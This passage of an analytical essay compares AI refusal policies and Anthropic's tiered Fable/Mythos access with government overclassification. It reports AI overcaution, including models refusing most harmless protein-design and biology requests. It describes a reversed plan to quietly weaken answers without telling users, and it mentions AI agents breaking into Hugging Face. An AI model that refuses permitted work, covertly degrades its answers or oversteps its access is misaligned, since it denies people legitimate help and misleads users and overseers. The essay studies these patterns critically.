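A company can also loosen its filters for people it trusts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of one model, both released on November 9, 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity filters. Mythos 5.2 has looser filters, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through two verification programs.

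This resembles a security clearance combined with need-to-know. Anthropic checks who applicants are and whether their work requires the restricted abilities. Someone approved for life sciences doesn't automatically get looser security filters.

Anthropic's system is better than the government's in one respect for the people it restricts. A biologist using Fable can see when the filter intervenes and apply for more access, while the Coast Guard officer never hears of the radar memo.

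Anthropic's approval process is harsher in another respect, because no outside panel can order the company to approve an applicant. A requester whom the Navy turns down can appeal to ISCAP, though the appeal is slow. Anthropic also does not seem to have published how many people apply, how many it rejects or how long applicants wait.

Students, independent researchers and others without a recognized employer are the most likely to be left out, along with people who need a restricted answer only once. A hospital engineer with a single question about a toxin is unlikely to go through verification to ask it. Foreign users have also had less access. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations, and said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

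Tiered access also shifts risk toward insiders, because a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory gets the looser filters, just as Aldrich Ames had a clearance while he spied for the Soviet Union. Verification should still keep out most strangers with bad intentions, so tiered access seems better than giving everyone the same filter.

### Checking the predictions

Refusals cluster in biology, chemistry and computer security, as the secrecy record predicted. Anthropic built its broadest filters for these fields. Beam's developers found that their model was less willing to answer harmless requests on safety-related topics, but no more likely than similar models to refuse ordinary ones. This is good evidence that whole subjects attract needless refusals, although nobody seems to have directly compared how often models refuse harmless questions about viruses and about tax law.

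The evidence also supports the prediction that specialists would lose the most. Claude Opus 4.7 refused three-quarters of harmless protein-design requests when leading models refused very few everyday ones. When Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter, the change helped patients and students first and left professional researchers waiting. Anthropic had a security reason for this order, since professionals' questions are the ones that could help build a weapon. Still, no one appears to have had experts judge real questions from both groups.

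If AI refusal resembles overclassification, AI systems should also refuse requests for material that is already public. Fable 5's first filter did catch ordinary educational questions about biology, most of which any textbook could answer. But Anthropic changed the filter to allow many of them within two months, while some of the records withdrawn from the National Archives remained unavailable for years. The protein-design requests are weaker evidence because they were for new plans, although the proteins were public and the methods established.

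It is much less clear that companies refuse more after a well-publicized harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misbehaving models, citing recent incidents, but in September it relaxed its cybersecurity filters. This is evidence against the prediction, but it is weak because another company's agents had caused the harm.

Refusals can also rise without a scandal. Refusals of harmless protein-design requests rose from 33 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 77 percent with 4.7. The increase added almost no protection on this test, because the earlier version already refused every dual-use request. Anthropic attributed Fable 5's broad filter to the model's capabilities, not to any past incident. Honest caution about a rare disaster would explain this at least as well as fear of blame.

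Complaints about withholding do seem to work, as the secrecy record suggested. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI and not tell the user when this happened. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company reversed this within 48 hours after a "massive negative reaction", and that users now see when the filter intervenes. Government secrecy has rarely changed that fast. The users here were AI developers, who probably have more influence over AI companies than toxicologists do.

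The record of government secrecy is least useful for predicting the effects of competition among AI companies. It gave little reason to expect that most companies would refuse so few harmless requests, or that some would refuse almost nothing. A biologist whom Claude Opus 4.7 turned away in May could have switched to any of 13 other models, so specialists had more choice than the comparison with officials implied. But three of those 13 would also have helped with nearly all of the plainly harmful requests. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, refusal rates on collections of harmful prompts ranged from 60 to 98 percent, although separate filters may have stopped some of the prompts that the models didn't refuse. Taken together, AI companies both refuse harmless requests and help with harmful ones, whereas officials err mostly toward too much secrecy.
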